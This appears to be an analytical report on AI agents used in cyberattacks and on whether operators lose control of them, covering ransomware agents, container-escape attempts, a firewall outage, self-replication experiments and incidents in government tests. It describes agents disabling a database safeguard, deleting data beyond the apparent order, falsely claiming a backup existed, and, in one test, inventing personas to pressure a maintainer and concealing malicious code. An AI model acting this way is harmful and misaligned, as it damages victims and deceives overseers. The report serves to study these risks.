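The agent sent more than 600 separate code payloads, each with its own purpose. Many contained comments explaining what the code was for and why a particular database was worth attacking. People rarely annotate a command they will use once, but language models do so by default. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, though a person could have pasted it into the attack.

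The details of the 31-second login repair make that much less likely. The agent's first attempt to use its new Nacos account failed. Twelve seconds later, it tried a default password and prepared a simpler one. Nineteen seconds after that, it deleted the faulty account and recreated it by a different method, and eleven seconds later it was logged in. A person copying error messages into a chatbot and code back out would have had to do so twice in that time. The agent made similar repairs elsewhere. When the server failed to delete a database because other data depended on it, the agent turned off the check that prevented the deletion and tried again.

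Clark also reports that, in sessions weeks apart, the agent read the text planted on the decoy and took an action that made sense only if it had understood the text. Reworr and Volkov used the same idea to distinguish models from scripts. This behavior is probably the best evidence here that a model was reading the results, but Clark doesn't disclose the text or the action, so outsiders can't judge how specific the response was.

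None of this shows that the agent worked without a person. Clark told CyberScoop that a human had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. He also said the model's own decisions drove the attack "end-to-end". Both statements can be true only if "the attack" means what happened after someone picked the target. The rapid repairs cover only short stretches of the work, so the operator may also have typed instructions between phases.

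Aaron Walton, a security analyst at Expel, objected that many second-hand reports had overlooked the human operator. Scholes quotes him as saying that Sysdig gave the name JadePuffer to the operator, but others were applying it to the agent. OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), another of its AI-written incident summaries, calls JadePuffer a piece of ransomware that acted "without human intervention". Clark's own wording makes the confusion easy, because he defines JadePuffer as the operator and then uses the name for whatever the agent does. The notes to Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an August episode with Clark as a guest, are more careful. They call the case "one of the first" of its kind and mention that a threat actor directed the attack.

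It is also unclear which model the operator used. CyberScoop reports evidence of several models and says the agent accessed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. In Clark's report, however, such keys are among the things the agent tried to steal, so its interest in a company's keys doesn't show that the company's model was running the attack.

### The missing key

The agent's code encrypted the records with a randomly generated key, which it printed once but did not save to a file or send to the operator's server. Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the records even by paying.

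This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The agent relied on printed output to learn what its commands had done. For example, when the file store returned data in an unexpected format, the agent's next payload could read that format, so the earlier result must have reached it. The agent also printed the contents of a stolen password file, and Clark writes that they appeared on the attacker's terminal. The printed key probably went back the same way.

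If the output did return, the agent framework would normally have added the key to the model's prompt, and may also have stored it in a session log. The operator could have had the key on their own machine without knowing it, or could have lost it if the framework kept no log or shortened the history. Clark may have unpublished reasons to think that the output never returned, but the absence of a command to save the key doesn't establish this.

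The victim may also have had a copy of the key, because the agent's code included it in the command it sent to the database server. If the server recorded its commands, the key could still be in those records, and the victim might be able to decrypt the data without paying. WatchGuard is wrong to attribute the permanent loss to the encryption algorithm, because anyone with the key can reverse this kind of encryption.

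A decryption key would restore only the 1,342 encrypted records. The victim would need a backup to recover the table of earlier versions and the deleted databases, which the agent had not encrypted.

### The claimed backup

According to a comment in the deletion code, the data was "already backed up" to a particular server. The server's address appears nowhere else in the material, and Clark found no evidence that anything was copied there. If the agent invented the backup, its comment made permanent deletions look reversible, and an operator who read it would have had no reason to stop the agent.

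However, Sysdig could see only what passed through its machine. The database server was open to the internet, and somebody had obtained its administrator password elsewhere. The operator or another agent could have copied the databases earlier by a different route and told this agent about it. Clark's interview with CyberScoop adds to the uncertainty, because he lists a staging server "used for the stolen data" among the things a person had set up. In his written report, he treats the backup as the agent's claim. The report is safer to rely on because it separates the agent's comment from evidence of copying.

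### A payment address from the documentation

The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address for payment that Bitcoin Wiki's *Invoice address* uses as its example of an address beginning with 3. It probably appears many times in language models' training data. It is also a working address. By Clark's count, it has 737 confirmed transactions and has received about 46 bitcoin in total. Someone has moved every deposit out immediately, so the balance is zero.

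Clark offers two explanations. The model may have reproduced the address from memory, in which case a stranger collects whatever people send to it. Or the operator may have given the agent an address they controlled, which happened to match the example.

The match can't be a coincidence, because an address of this type encodes a 160-bit number, and a newly created one has about one chance in 10<sup>48</sup> of matching a given example. The address could belong to the operator only if they already controlled the one in the documentation, which is possible but unlikely. The 737 transactions show that somebody can spend the money, but not that the operator can, and Clark connects none of them to this victim.

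A third explanation, which Clark doesn't discuss, is that the operator copied the example into a template as a placeholder and forgot to replace it. Clark lists the address among his four lines of evidence that a model was at work, but people copy examples from documentation too, so it is much weaker evidence than the repaired login.

The operator might still have collected the ransom despite the wrong payment address. The note also gave an email address, and a cautious victim would probably have written to ask for proof before paying. The operator could then have supplied a different payment address. The money would have gone to the wrong address only if the victim had paid without writing first.

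### The return with a purpose-built program

Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the operator returned to the same Langflow server in July, from the same network address. This time the agent tried to install EncForge, a ransomware program that searches for about 180 types of file. These include the main formats for trained AI models, training data, and the indexes that AI systems use to search documents. Clark estimates that rebuilding one AI model used by a business would cost between $75,000 and $500,000.

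The agent tried to download EncForge but saw that the file had not arrived. When Sysdig's researchers retrieved the program, they found that its name on the operator's server began with a dot, which the agent had left out of its request. The download may have failed only because of this mistake. Instead of correcting the name, the agent spent about five and a half minutes writing and revising scripts to escape its container, an isolated environment on the host machine, and run EncForge on the host itself.

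Clark describes the result as a working escape, but the final script was supposed to copy EncForge from the place where the agent had just failed to find it. Clark reports no encrypted files, and the machine was almost certainly a decoy. The second campaign has no known victim, so it is more useful as evidence of what the operator wanted.

EncForge's design avoids both of the apparent faults in the first extortion. It encrypts files with one key, then encrypts that key with a public key built into the program, so whoever holds the matching private key can restore the files. A companion tool creates the key pairs. If interrupted, EncForge can resume without corrupting files by encrypting them twice. Its ransom note contains no payment address and tells victims to email and wait for instructions.

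EncForge's design suggests extortion, although Clark calls this a "destruction-first playbook", partly because EncForge can't steal data and encryption is therefore its only threat. Someone who only wanted to destroy files wouldn't need a private key or careful resumption. EncForge contains code to delete Windows' automatic backup copies, but extortionists want that too, since a victim who can restore files has less reason to pay.

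EncForge's note gives the same email address as the June note. After the first attack, Clark questioned whether a model had made up the contact details. The operator later built the address into a program on their own server, so a model is unlikely to have invented it. An imitator could have copied it from Sysdig's first report, but would have gained nothing by sending victims to somebody else's inbox. The operator almost certainly reads that mail, so the June note probably gave the victim a real way to negotiate.

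### Four readings

The evidence allows four accounts of the June attack, and they have very different consequences for the question of control.

| Reading | What the agent's conduct would then be |
|---|---|
| The agent defeated its operator's aim | Botched work that harmed the operator, with the deletions possibly overreach |
| An unskilled operator gave a poor order | Botched work within broad delegated discretion |
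| The operator wanted destruction, or money for data they would never return | Obedience |
| The key or the data reached the operator unseen | Obedience, or a much smaller mistake than Sysdig supposes |

Walton prefers the second reading. In his account, an amateur let a model encrypt a system without making sure anyone stored the keys, and didn't provide their own Bitcoin address. This fits the record but doesn't rule out the first reading. Even an unskilled extortionist would normally want the key kept, so the agent would have done the job badly in either case. The two readings differ mainly over the deletions. If the operator asked only for encryption and a ransom demand, the agent widened the task when it deleted further databases. If the operator told it to do whatever would make the victim pay, the agent chose deletion as a way to do that.

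Incompetence is a plausible explanation because both criminals and AI agents have destroyed data by mistake. RansomLook's *VECT 2.0 Ransomware* describes a conventional program with two design defects that destroy data so that no key can recover it, and agents working for lawful users have deleted databases that their owners needed.

The agent updated the ransom note with an exact count, and the note gave a working email address. Both facts are hard to reconcile with pure sabotage. A false ransom demand fits better, because an operator running such a fraud would want a convincing note and wouldn't care about the key. In a discussion under Slashdot's *AI Agent Executes 'First' End-To-End Ransomware Attack*, one reader pointed out that victims pay because the attacker claims to be able to restore the data, and discover the truth too late. Another replied that this would work only once or twice.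 WatchGuard classes the attack partly as a "wiper", software that destroys data, but that label describes the effect on the victim and doesn't show what the operator intended.

EncForge is the best evidence against the view that the ransom demand was false, because its key system makes sense only for someone who might return the files. But it is evidence about July, and the operator may have changed their plans since June or obtained a ready-made program whose features they had not chosen.

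It may also be the closest thing to a recorded reaction from the operator, who kept using an agent but no longer let it improvise the encryption. On July 2, another Slashdot reader had predicted that attackers would learn to have the agent run a known script once it was inside. The change looks as if the operator was unhappy with the first result and corrected it. But the operator may have learned about the faults from Sysdig's July 1 report, and nobody knows when work on EncForge began.

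The fourth reading has more support for the key than for the data. The agent depended on printed output, so the key probably came back, but a backup by another route is only possible. Having the key would not explain the deletions, which, without a backup, destroyed most of what the operator could have sold.

Most likely, a careless or inexperienced operator ordered an extortion and left the method to the agent, which carried it out badly. If so, the agent botched its handling of the key and the payment address, and the deletions are at most suspected overreach. They would count as loss of control in the broad sense only if they went against the operator's intent, which remains unproven. Nothing suggests loss of control in the strict sense. The operator apparently sent an agent back to the same server within weeks, which someone would be unlikely to do with a tool they could no longer stop.

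The original order would resolve most of the dispute over intent. Emails between the operator and the victim could resolve the dispute over the key, because if the operator had sent a working key, there would have been something to ransom.

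## Harm to third parties, and malware that outran its makers

The JadePuffer agent's lost key may have cost its operator a ransom, but most of the harm that criminals' agents do falls on other people. Operators intend much of that harm. It is evidence of a control problem only if the operator did not intend it and the agent's own choices helped cause it.

### A test for collateral damage

Collateral damage is harm that the operator did not seek, whoever suffers it. The operator who ran three agent frameworks against hundreds of online shops took at least 600,000 unexpired credit card records from two companies, according to Sela. The cardholders had never dealt with him, but their losses are not collateral damage because he was after their card numbers. One shop lost data when the agent's cleanup went wrong, and that loss is collateral damage even though the shop was his target.

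One way to tell whether harm was collateral is to ask whether the operator would have thought the job just as successful without it. Making files unreadable is not collateral for a ransomware operator, because nobody pays to unlock files that still open. A card thief gains nothing from a ruined database, so that damage is collateral. Damage that an operator foresaw but didn't care about is also collateral, though he is no less to blame for it.

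An agent can also decide where the harm its operator intends will fall. The suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code against six organizations in late June 2026 asked it which of one victim's databases mattered most. It picked two, and Hyrax's *Ransomware Affiliate Used Claude Code to Plan Intrusions Across Six Orgs* (2026) describes them as the ones whose loss would hurt the business most. The operator wanted any harm their theft caused, although he could not have named the databases beforehand.

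We can test whether an agent's choices caused collateral damage by asking what a fixed script, and then a person of ordinary skill, would have done with the same order. If the script would have done the same damage, the cause is the order or the method. If the script would have stopped but a person might have carried on and caused the damage, the cause is the agent's improvisation. If neither the script nor the person would have caused it, the damage probably comes from a weakness of AI models, such as acting on an invented fact.

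In two other cases that Help Net Security describes, tools written without AI would have done the same harm. The operator of Zerofot used Codex and Claude Code to build a scanner that searched the internet for files their owners had exposed by mistake. Between April 5 and May 23, 2026, it collected 2,975 working keys and other credentials from 1,742 machines, as the operator intended. RAGE, an attack program that appears to be largely AI-written, installs cryptocurrency miners on other people's servers. The thief wants only the processing power, so if a company's website slows down, that is collateral damage, but every miner takes capacity from whatever else the machine is doing.

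Responsibility for the destroyed shop data is harder to assign. A script following the cleanup instructions in the operator's playbook would have deleted the same data, which would make the operator the source of the damage. But Sela's summary describes the cleanup routine as the agent's own, and the operator used Hermes to coordinate the campaign. Hermes can write and edit its own reusable instructions, called skills. If the agent wrote the cleanup steps, the bad choice was the agent's, even if the steps later looked like a standing order. The playbook's edit history might show who wrote them, but Sela doesn't describe one.

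The operator's typed orders suggest he wanted a much narrower cleanup. In one he told the agent to "first delete the js we uploaded, clear the temporary files" ("js" is JavaScript, code that runs on web pages). In another he checked that some of his code on a shop's site would not stand out. A thief who wants to go unnoticed has good reason to leave the shop's own data alone. Sela quotes no order to destroy it, but doesn't connect the quoted orders to the shop that lost its data.

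It is also unclear how often this happened. Sela mentions one case of destroyed data at the top of the report and disruption in "some of the breaches" further down. Of the 105 attack projects from mid-September, 57 were already gone from the server, so even a careful count would cover fewer than half.

### The firewall at an Australian utility

The ransomware operator's agent also caused the clearest known case of collateral damage from an agent's choice. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried to change settings on the firewall of one of his six victims, an Australian energy utility. A firewall controls traffic in and out of a network. Claude first tried the firewall's programming interface, the normal route for software, but the requests failed. It then downloaded the configuration file, edited it and uploaded it again, and the firewall became unreachable.

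Rankiteo's *Claude Code Helps Ransomware Operator Steal LDAP Passwords*, a summary of Gambit Security's report, adds that the upload triggered a full restore, which replaces all of a virtual firewall's settings at once, including those nobody meant to change. Rankiteo quotes the agent's log: "Yeah, I screwed up I shouldn't have done a full config restore." The admission fits the order of events, but it is weak evidence of the technical cause because AI models readily accept blame when a user complains. The "Yeah" suggests that the agent was answering a message from the operator. Rankiteo doesn't quote such a message, but if the operator had noticed the outage and objected, it would be the best evidence of what he wanted.

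Hyrax says the attacker had not intended disruption. This is second-hand, and Hyrax sells software for governing coding agents, so it profits when an agent looks careless. But the rest of the case supports the claim. Gambit linked the operator, with medium confidence, to The Gentlemen, a scheme that supplies ransomware to affiliates for a share of the ransom. Sophos' *GOLD SHERWOOD*, a profile of the group behind the scheme, explains that the group steals data and holds it to ransom before encrypting any files. An affiliate who works in that order needs to avoid disrupting the network until the data is out. A firewall that stops working alerts the victim and may cut off the intruder's access. Claude had also created a hidden account for remote access that the operator reused across victims, and such an account is useless on a firewall that doesn't respond.

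The operator almost certainly didn't want this outage at this point in the attack. Ransomware uses encryption to cause disruption that a victim may pay to end, but the utility didn't need him to repair a firewall.

None of these accounts estimates what the outage cost or reports that anyone lost power. Rankiteo says that external scans found the firewall still unreachable, but they would have found the same if the utility had unplugged or replaced the device after discovering the intruder. Rankiteo also rates the attack as a threat to the utility's existence but gives no figures for its losses. The documented harm is a firewall outage of unknown length at the utility itself. Nobody has documented harm to its customers, though an attack on an energy supplier could affect thousands of them.

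A fixed script would probably have stopped or kept retrying when the interface rejected its requests. Claude instead improvised by uploading an edited configuration, which caused the damage. A hurried human intruder might well have done the same, since this is an ordinary way to manage a firewall, and administrators have long locked themselves out of devices by mistake. A careful administrator would have set the old configuration to return automatically if the connection dropped. Claude had a copy of the old configuration but probably could not send it to a device that no longer answered.

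This was most likely botched work that harmed the operator. He wanted the settings changed, and he would probably have agreed if Claude had shown him a plan to upload an edited file. The upload would be a means he didn't want, and so overreach, only if he understood the risk to the whole device well enough to refuse. He may even have approved it. Rankiteo says he used Claude interactively and passed it the output of commands, but none of the accounts gives his approval settings.

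Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count an operator's inability to reverse an unwanted outcome as loss of control, and by that standard he lost control. The broad sense used here fits less well, because the agent was working on the task he had set and only the result went against his wishes. Nothing suggests he lost control in the strict sense, since he could apparently have ended the session at any time.

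### Programs that did more than their makers wanted

People lost control of their malicious software long before software could choose its own methods. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he wanted to demonstrate weak security without disrupting anyone's work, so the worm checked whether a machine already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would protect their machines by faking a positive result, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven.

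That rule slowed the build-up of copies but could not stop it. If nearly every machine already has the worm, and each copy contacts *k* machines before a restart wipes it out, each copy leaves an average of *k*/7 new ones. The total shrinks only if *k* is below seven. If *k* is 70, each copy leaves ten more. Morris had counted on restarts, which usually came every week or two, to clear away the extra copies, but he badly underestimated how often the worm would contact the same machines. By a widely repeated rough estimate, it reached about 6,000 computers, and many slowed to a halt. Morris and a friend sent instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

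Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause damage, but the court held that intentionally entering the computers without authorization was enough. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act still contains an offence of this kind, so an intruder whose agent accidentally wrecks a machine can't defend himself by saying he only wanted the data.

NotPetya caused far more damage, though perhaps less of it was accidental. Russian military hackers released it in June 2017 through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. It spread through internal networks by itself, using stolen passwords and attack code leaked from the US National Security Agency, and made the computers it reached unusable. It did not check which country a computer was in, so it spread from Ukrainian offices through the global networks of multinational companies, crippling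 the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The US government estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

Some researchers think the attackers meant to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine, in which case much of the damage abroad was intended. The harm to Rosneft doesn't easily fit that plan. At the very least, the attackers accepted a large risk of harm abroad, because a program that spreads by itself and isn't limited to one country is likely to reach others.

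In the Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021, the software apparently worked as its makers intended. The DarkSide group supplied ransomware to partners who chose their own victims. One partner attacked the business computers of a company whose pipeline carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down to keep the attack from reaching the control systems, and petrol stations ran dry. DarkSide then announced, "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society", and promised to check its partners' targets in future. A gang under that much pressure would say this whether or not it was true. But the attention was bad for business, and within the week DarkSide announced that it was closing. It had let a partner choose the victim, and it had no control over how the victim would respond.

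Ransomware gangs have also destroyed files they meant to sell back. In December 2019 the security company Emsisoft warned that the decryption tool the Ryuk gang gave to paying victims cut one byte too many from the end of some large files. Many files still work without that byte, but some database and virtual disk files don't. VECT 2.0, a conventional ransomware program, ruins large files earlier, during encryption. The security company Check Point found that it encrypts each large file in several parts, using a different one-time value for each part, and saves only the last value. Decryption requires these values, so nobody, including the people who wrote the program, can restore the other parts.

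### What changes with agents

The older cases and the agent cases differ most in what caused the damage and in whether running the software again would cause the same damage.

| Incident | What went beyond the plan | Where the damage came from | Would a repeat do the same damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | The number of copies | One badly chosen number in the code | Yes, on any similar network |
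| NotPetya | The spread abroad, if the attackers didn't want it | Automatic spreading with no check on location | Yes, wherever networks cross borders |
| Colonial Pipeline | The fuel shortage | A partner's choice of victim and the victim's own shutdown | Only with a similar victim |
| Ryuk and VECT 2.0 | The permanent loss of files | Coding errors | Yes, for every file of the affected kind |
| Online shop | The loss of the shop's data | Cleanup instructions of uncertain authorship | Probably, until someone changes them |
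| Australian firewall | The outage | The agent's fallback after its requests failed | Unknown |

The utility's firewall outage is the only one of these that came from a method the software devised during the attack. Anyone who read the Morris worm's code could have predicted that copies would pile up, and Check Point's analysis applies to every copy of VECT 2.0 with the same error. Reading Claude Code's program would not have let anyone predict the outage, because the model turned to the upload only after its first attempt failed.

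Results may have varied within the same campaign. Rankiteo describes a firewall job in which Claude redirected logins to capture a password and then restored the original configuration. Rankiteo doesn't say whether this was the firewall that later failed. If it wasn't, the same model handled a delicate change safely on one firewall and disabled another. The devices and the operator's orders may also have differed, so two jobs aren't enough to tell how much of the variation came from the model.

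Sela's evidence is broader. Cairn, the framework that carried out most of the break-ins in mid-September, chose its route into each company during the attack, and the routes mostly differed from victim to victim. In one attack it went from a login form to full control of a server, and from there through shared storage to the company's blog. The cost of a scan also varied, from $3.13 to $79.31 across the 101 completed scans that the operator reviewed. Much of this variation probably comes from differences between the shops, and cost doesn't measure damage. But an investigator who works out how an agent harmed one shop may still know little about what it did to the next.

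Variation can also limit harm, because one bad choice by an agent usually affects one victim, whereas a faulty number in a worm affects every machine the worm reaches. This protection disappears when an agent's choice becomes part of a script or a standing instruction. The BabidiGhost agent took over 1,093 servers, probably with scripts it had written, and a careless deletion step in one of them could have wiped hundreds of databases. The shop's cleanup instructions carry the same risk on a smaller scale, and they are more worrying than the firewall outage because they may affect the next shop too.

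Criminals have long faced the consequences of decisions made by people they delegate to, as DarkSide did with its partners. But a partner who attacks a fuel pipeline risks prison, so he has some reason to consider what might happen. An agent can't be imprisoned, and it may change a machine before its operator has learned what the machine is for. A single operator can also delegate such decisions to agents more than a hundred times in a week, for about $25 a target. Even so, the unintended damage that investigators have traced to criminals' agents is tiny compared with NotPetya's.

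An agent is also easier to stop than a worm. Each copy of the Morris worm ran on a victim's machine and needed nothing more from its maker. Claude needed a new response from Anthropic's servers for each step, so either the operator or Anthropic could have cut it off. Only an agent that can sustain itself would escape that limit. Cutting off an agent helps when the damage builds up over hours, but at the utility a single upload was enough to cause the damage.

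## Whether an agent keeps running when its operator is gone

Loss of control in the strict sense requires an agent that nobody can reliably stop. No published account of the operators described so far shows one trying and failing to stop an agent, but this is only limited reassurance because few of them seem to have tried. The clearest attempt was when bandcampro complained about posts going out all night, and Gemini changed the schedule as he wished.

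An agent can also keep running after its operator is gone without being out of control. If a hacker's agent went on attacking after police arrested him, they might still be able to unplug the server that ran it. An agent that depends on its operator's account, computer or money stops when the operator withdraws them, so the operator could lose the power to stop it only if it could run without all three.

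### What the agent would need

| Need | Does a criminal case show it? |
|---|---|
| A model that keeps answering | Yes, on models that attackers hijacked |
| A computer to run the agent framework | Yes, on hijacked machines, but people put the agents there |
| Money or stolen credit | Partly; people obtained it, and no agent is known to have paid its own way |
| A way to start again after an interruption | For hidden access and mining software, but not for an agent |
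| A goal that doesn't end | Yes, in one agent's instructions |

Security researchers call the theft of access to AI models "LLMjacking". On June 12, 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker using somebody else's exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Sysdig also cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a program for hosting AI models on one's own hardware. Many of them probably host models too weak to direct an attack. Criminals can also buy stolen access, which Sysdig found on sale through Telegram and Discord.

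Stolen credit may not last long, because a large bill tends to reveal the theft. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* warns that a victim's bill can reach $100,000 in minutes. A hijacked model on the victim's own hardware is a safer source because it produces no such bill, and the owner may notice only that the machine has become slow.

Criminals' agents have also had access to many computers. The attacker in the OALABS case ran agents on servers he had broken into, and BabidiGhost's agent took over more than a thousand. But the OALABS attacker installed the agents himself, and nothing suggests that BabidiGhost's agent moved itself onto any of the machines it captured. These agents leave behind ordinary malicious software. The JadePuffer agent's half-hourly task, for example, maintained the operator's access, but the task could not make decisions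 once the agent had stopped.

The goal is the easiest of the five to supply, because an agent that somebody has told to keep infecting computers doesn't need an agenda of its own to carry on after that person has left. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Sceptics told Ortutay that the agents companies had described as "going rogue" were pursuing goals that people had set. This is a fair objection to talk of machines with their own agenda, but it matters less to whether an agent keeps running without its operator.

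### The agent in Symantec's decoy

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured the instructions for an agent that came close to this design. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model. According to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026), the agent's operators mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it their entire working prompt. The prompt told the model to look for new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without asking anyone for approval. The operators called this "Skynet" mode, after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

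At ten seconds a step, 100,000 steps would take more than eleven days. By comparison, BabidiGhost's agent sent its model fewer than 6,000 requests in nine days, with its operator typing orders throughout. The run would still stop at 100,000 steps, even though its goal had no natural end, and the agent would continue only if the operators or their software started another run.

There is little evidence that anyone used the agent. Antipov (2026), in *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий*, reports no confirmed break-in. The captured prompt included a history of three earlier attempts on a legitimate training platform, in which the agent had looked for flaws and found nothing it could use. So the operators had probably run the agent with a working model before, perhaps as a trial. The decoy executed none of the agent's tools. It logged more than 127,000 outside requests, but that number doesn't indicate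 how many such agents exist, because most of the requests came from people or programs looking for exposed models or configuration files, or trying stolen keys.

The operators could probably still have stopped the agent. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, explains that the hijacked model does the planning while the tool's own modules carry out the scanning, break-ins and mining. The software that sent the prompt to the decoy was therefore running on another computer. Whoever controlled that computer could have ended the agent by shutting the software down, however many models it had found. Miners already installed on victims' machines would have kept running, as they do after any conventional attack. None of the three accounts gives the software's location. If it ran on a hijacked machine, the operators could have lost access, but the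 machine's owner could still have turned it off.

These accounts also don't describe what the agent did when the decoy failed to act as a working model. A model that doesn't respond can't start a search for its replacement, so ordinary code in the framework would have to make the switch. The tool had the means to switch, because it could search the internet for exposed models, and most of them accept requests in the same format. The next day the decoy received another request from a different address, asking it to decode a script that installed a miner. The same operators may have sent it, but the request was for a different task and doesn't show that the agent had recovered by itself.

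Symantec's find is best treated as a design. It shows that criminals want an agent that runs for days at a stranger's expense and have written most of the instructions for one, but it doesn't show that the agent could keep itself running.

### What has stopped criminals' agents so far

An AI company can stop an agent that uses its model by closing the account or revoking the access key. OpenAI disabled an account it linked to the operator of the DeepSeek agent, and Anthropic says it disrupted the state-linked espionage campaign of 2025. BabidiGhost's provider stopped his agent by revoking its key, but he was still typing orders eleven days later, apparently because he had found another way to reach a model.

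An AI company can stop an agent by withdrawing a model only if the company notices the abuse and the agent depends on that model. The attacker in the Mexican government breaches used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 for about seven weeks. The operator CloudSEK described ran Claude Code and Codex on a Chinese model, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could withdraw.

Open-weight models weaken a provider's control over an agent much further. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. An operator who does this has no account for a provider to close, and can train the model further to remove its tendency to refuse. An agent that hijacks a stranger's open-weight model has the same advantages without the cost of the hardware.

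Shutting down servers still works against such an agent. In the OALABS case, the owner of the hijacked machine ended its use by cleaning it, without needing help from an AI company. A control system on a blockchain has no single server to seize, but the operator in the CloudSEK case never deployed his. Taking down a server doesn't stop an agent that is also running elsewhere, which is why experiments on self-replication matter.

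### Agents that copy themselves

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether an agent could break into a server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. The Palisade Research study used isolated test machines. The researchers gave the agent a single prompt to attack a named target, obtain login details and install the model and its framework. The agents ran unattended, and a run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

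| Model that carried out the attack | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

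The Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied themselves. Claude and GPT installed a Qwen model instead, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. The 81% for Claude therefore measures skill at breaking into computers and installing a model. A Claude agent that spread this way would leave a weaker model to continue the work, but Anthropic could not cut that model off. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded only 6% of the time. Given how quickly success rates rose, models released since the study would probably do better.

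Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. In the main series with the largest Qwen model, 9% of attempts succeeded from the second machine and 6% from the third, again excluding refusals. An agent with one try at each stage would complete all three about once in a thousand attempts, but nothing limits an agent to one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and a copy makes *n* attempts before somebody shuts it down, it leaves *np* new copies on average, and the population grows when *np* is above one. That would take four attempts at a 33% success rate, or about seventeen at 6%. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion.

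Those success rates come from very easy targets. Each test server had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details that real websites rarely store there. The agents also received the target's address. Outside the laboratory they would have to find servers that were reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a powerful enough graphics processor, which Air and colleagues consider the likely main bottleneck. The largest Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes, so a defender could notice the traffic from copying it, although companies that work with AI routinely move files of that size.

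An agent like the one Symantec found could avoid much of this difficulty. It needs only a small program and a connection to somebody else's model, so it doesn't have to move 119 gigabytes or find a graphics processor. But it depends on exposed models staying online, and their owners can close them.

In one test, the researchers used a chain of four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with one prompt and didn't intervene again. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it broke into the other three in turn, each through a different flaw, and left a working copy on each. The researchers had arranged for the same address to lead from each machine to the next, so the model didn't have to search for targets in this test either.

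All of these agents copied themselves because the prompt told them to. The evidence on whether agents would do so unasked is mixed. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although measured replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested agents that managed servers and faced a threat of termination. DeepSeek-V3 replicated itself in 90% of trials and a later DeepSeek model, R1, in 20%, while two Llama models never succeeded. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar test, in which an automated process keeps shutting down services that an agent has to maintain. In such tests, making copies can be a sensible way to do the assigned job, so a high replication rate isn't good evidence that survival is itself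 one of the model's goals.

A criminal could lose control of a replicating agent even if the agent has no goals of its own. Air and colleagues were able to end their chain after the third break-in because they had access to all four machines. A criminal's copies would run on strangers' servers, and he could stop them only if each one kept accepting his commands. If he had not included a way to send commands, or a copy had set it up badly, he would have to ask the servers' owners to switch them off. No known criminal case has reached that point.

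## Overreach in authorized tests and ordinary use

Criminals almost never explain what they would have accepted from an agent, so many of their cases yield only a suspicion of overreach. Lawful operators do explain this, sometimes at length. In the second half of 2026, a government institute and two AI companies published accounts of agents that had attacked strangers during tests, and all three said they had not intended the attacks. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but they also have the prompts, the logs and often the number of runs, which investigators of criminal cases usually lack.

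### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability in cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a trial of seven models on two such ranges in July 2026. The institute gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI, which had models in the trial, stresses that this setup doesn't reflect ordinary deployment.

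In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organizations outside the ranges. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, most of them part of one sustained effort by Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to pressure a real maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent strangers messages and files meant to get them or their coding agents to run malicious code.

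The overall rate of 8% hides a large difference between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

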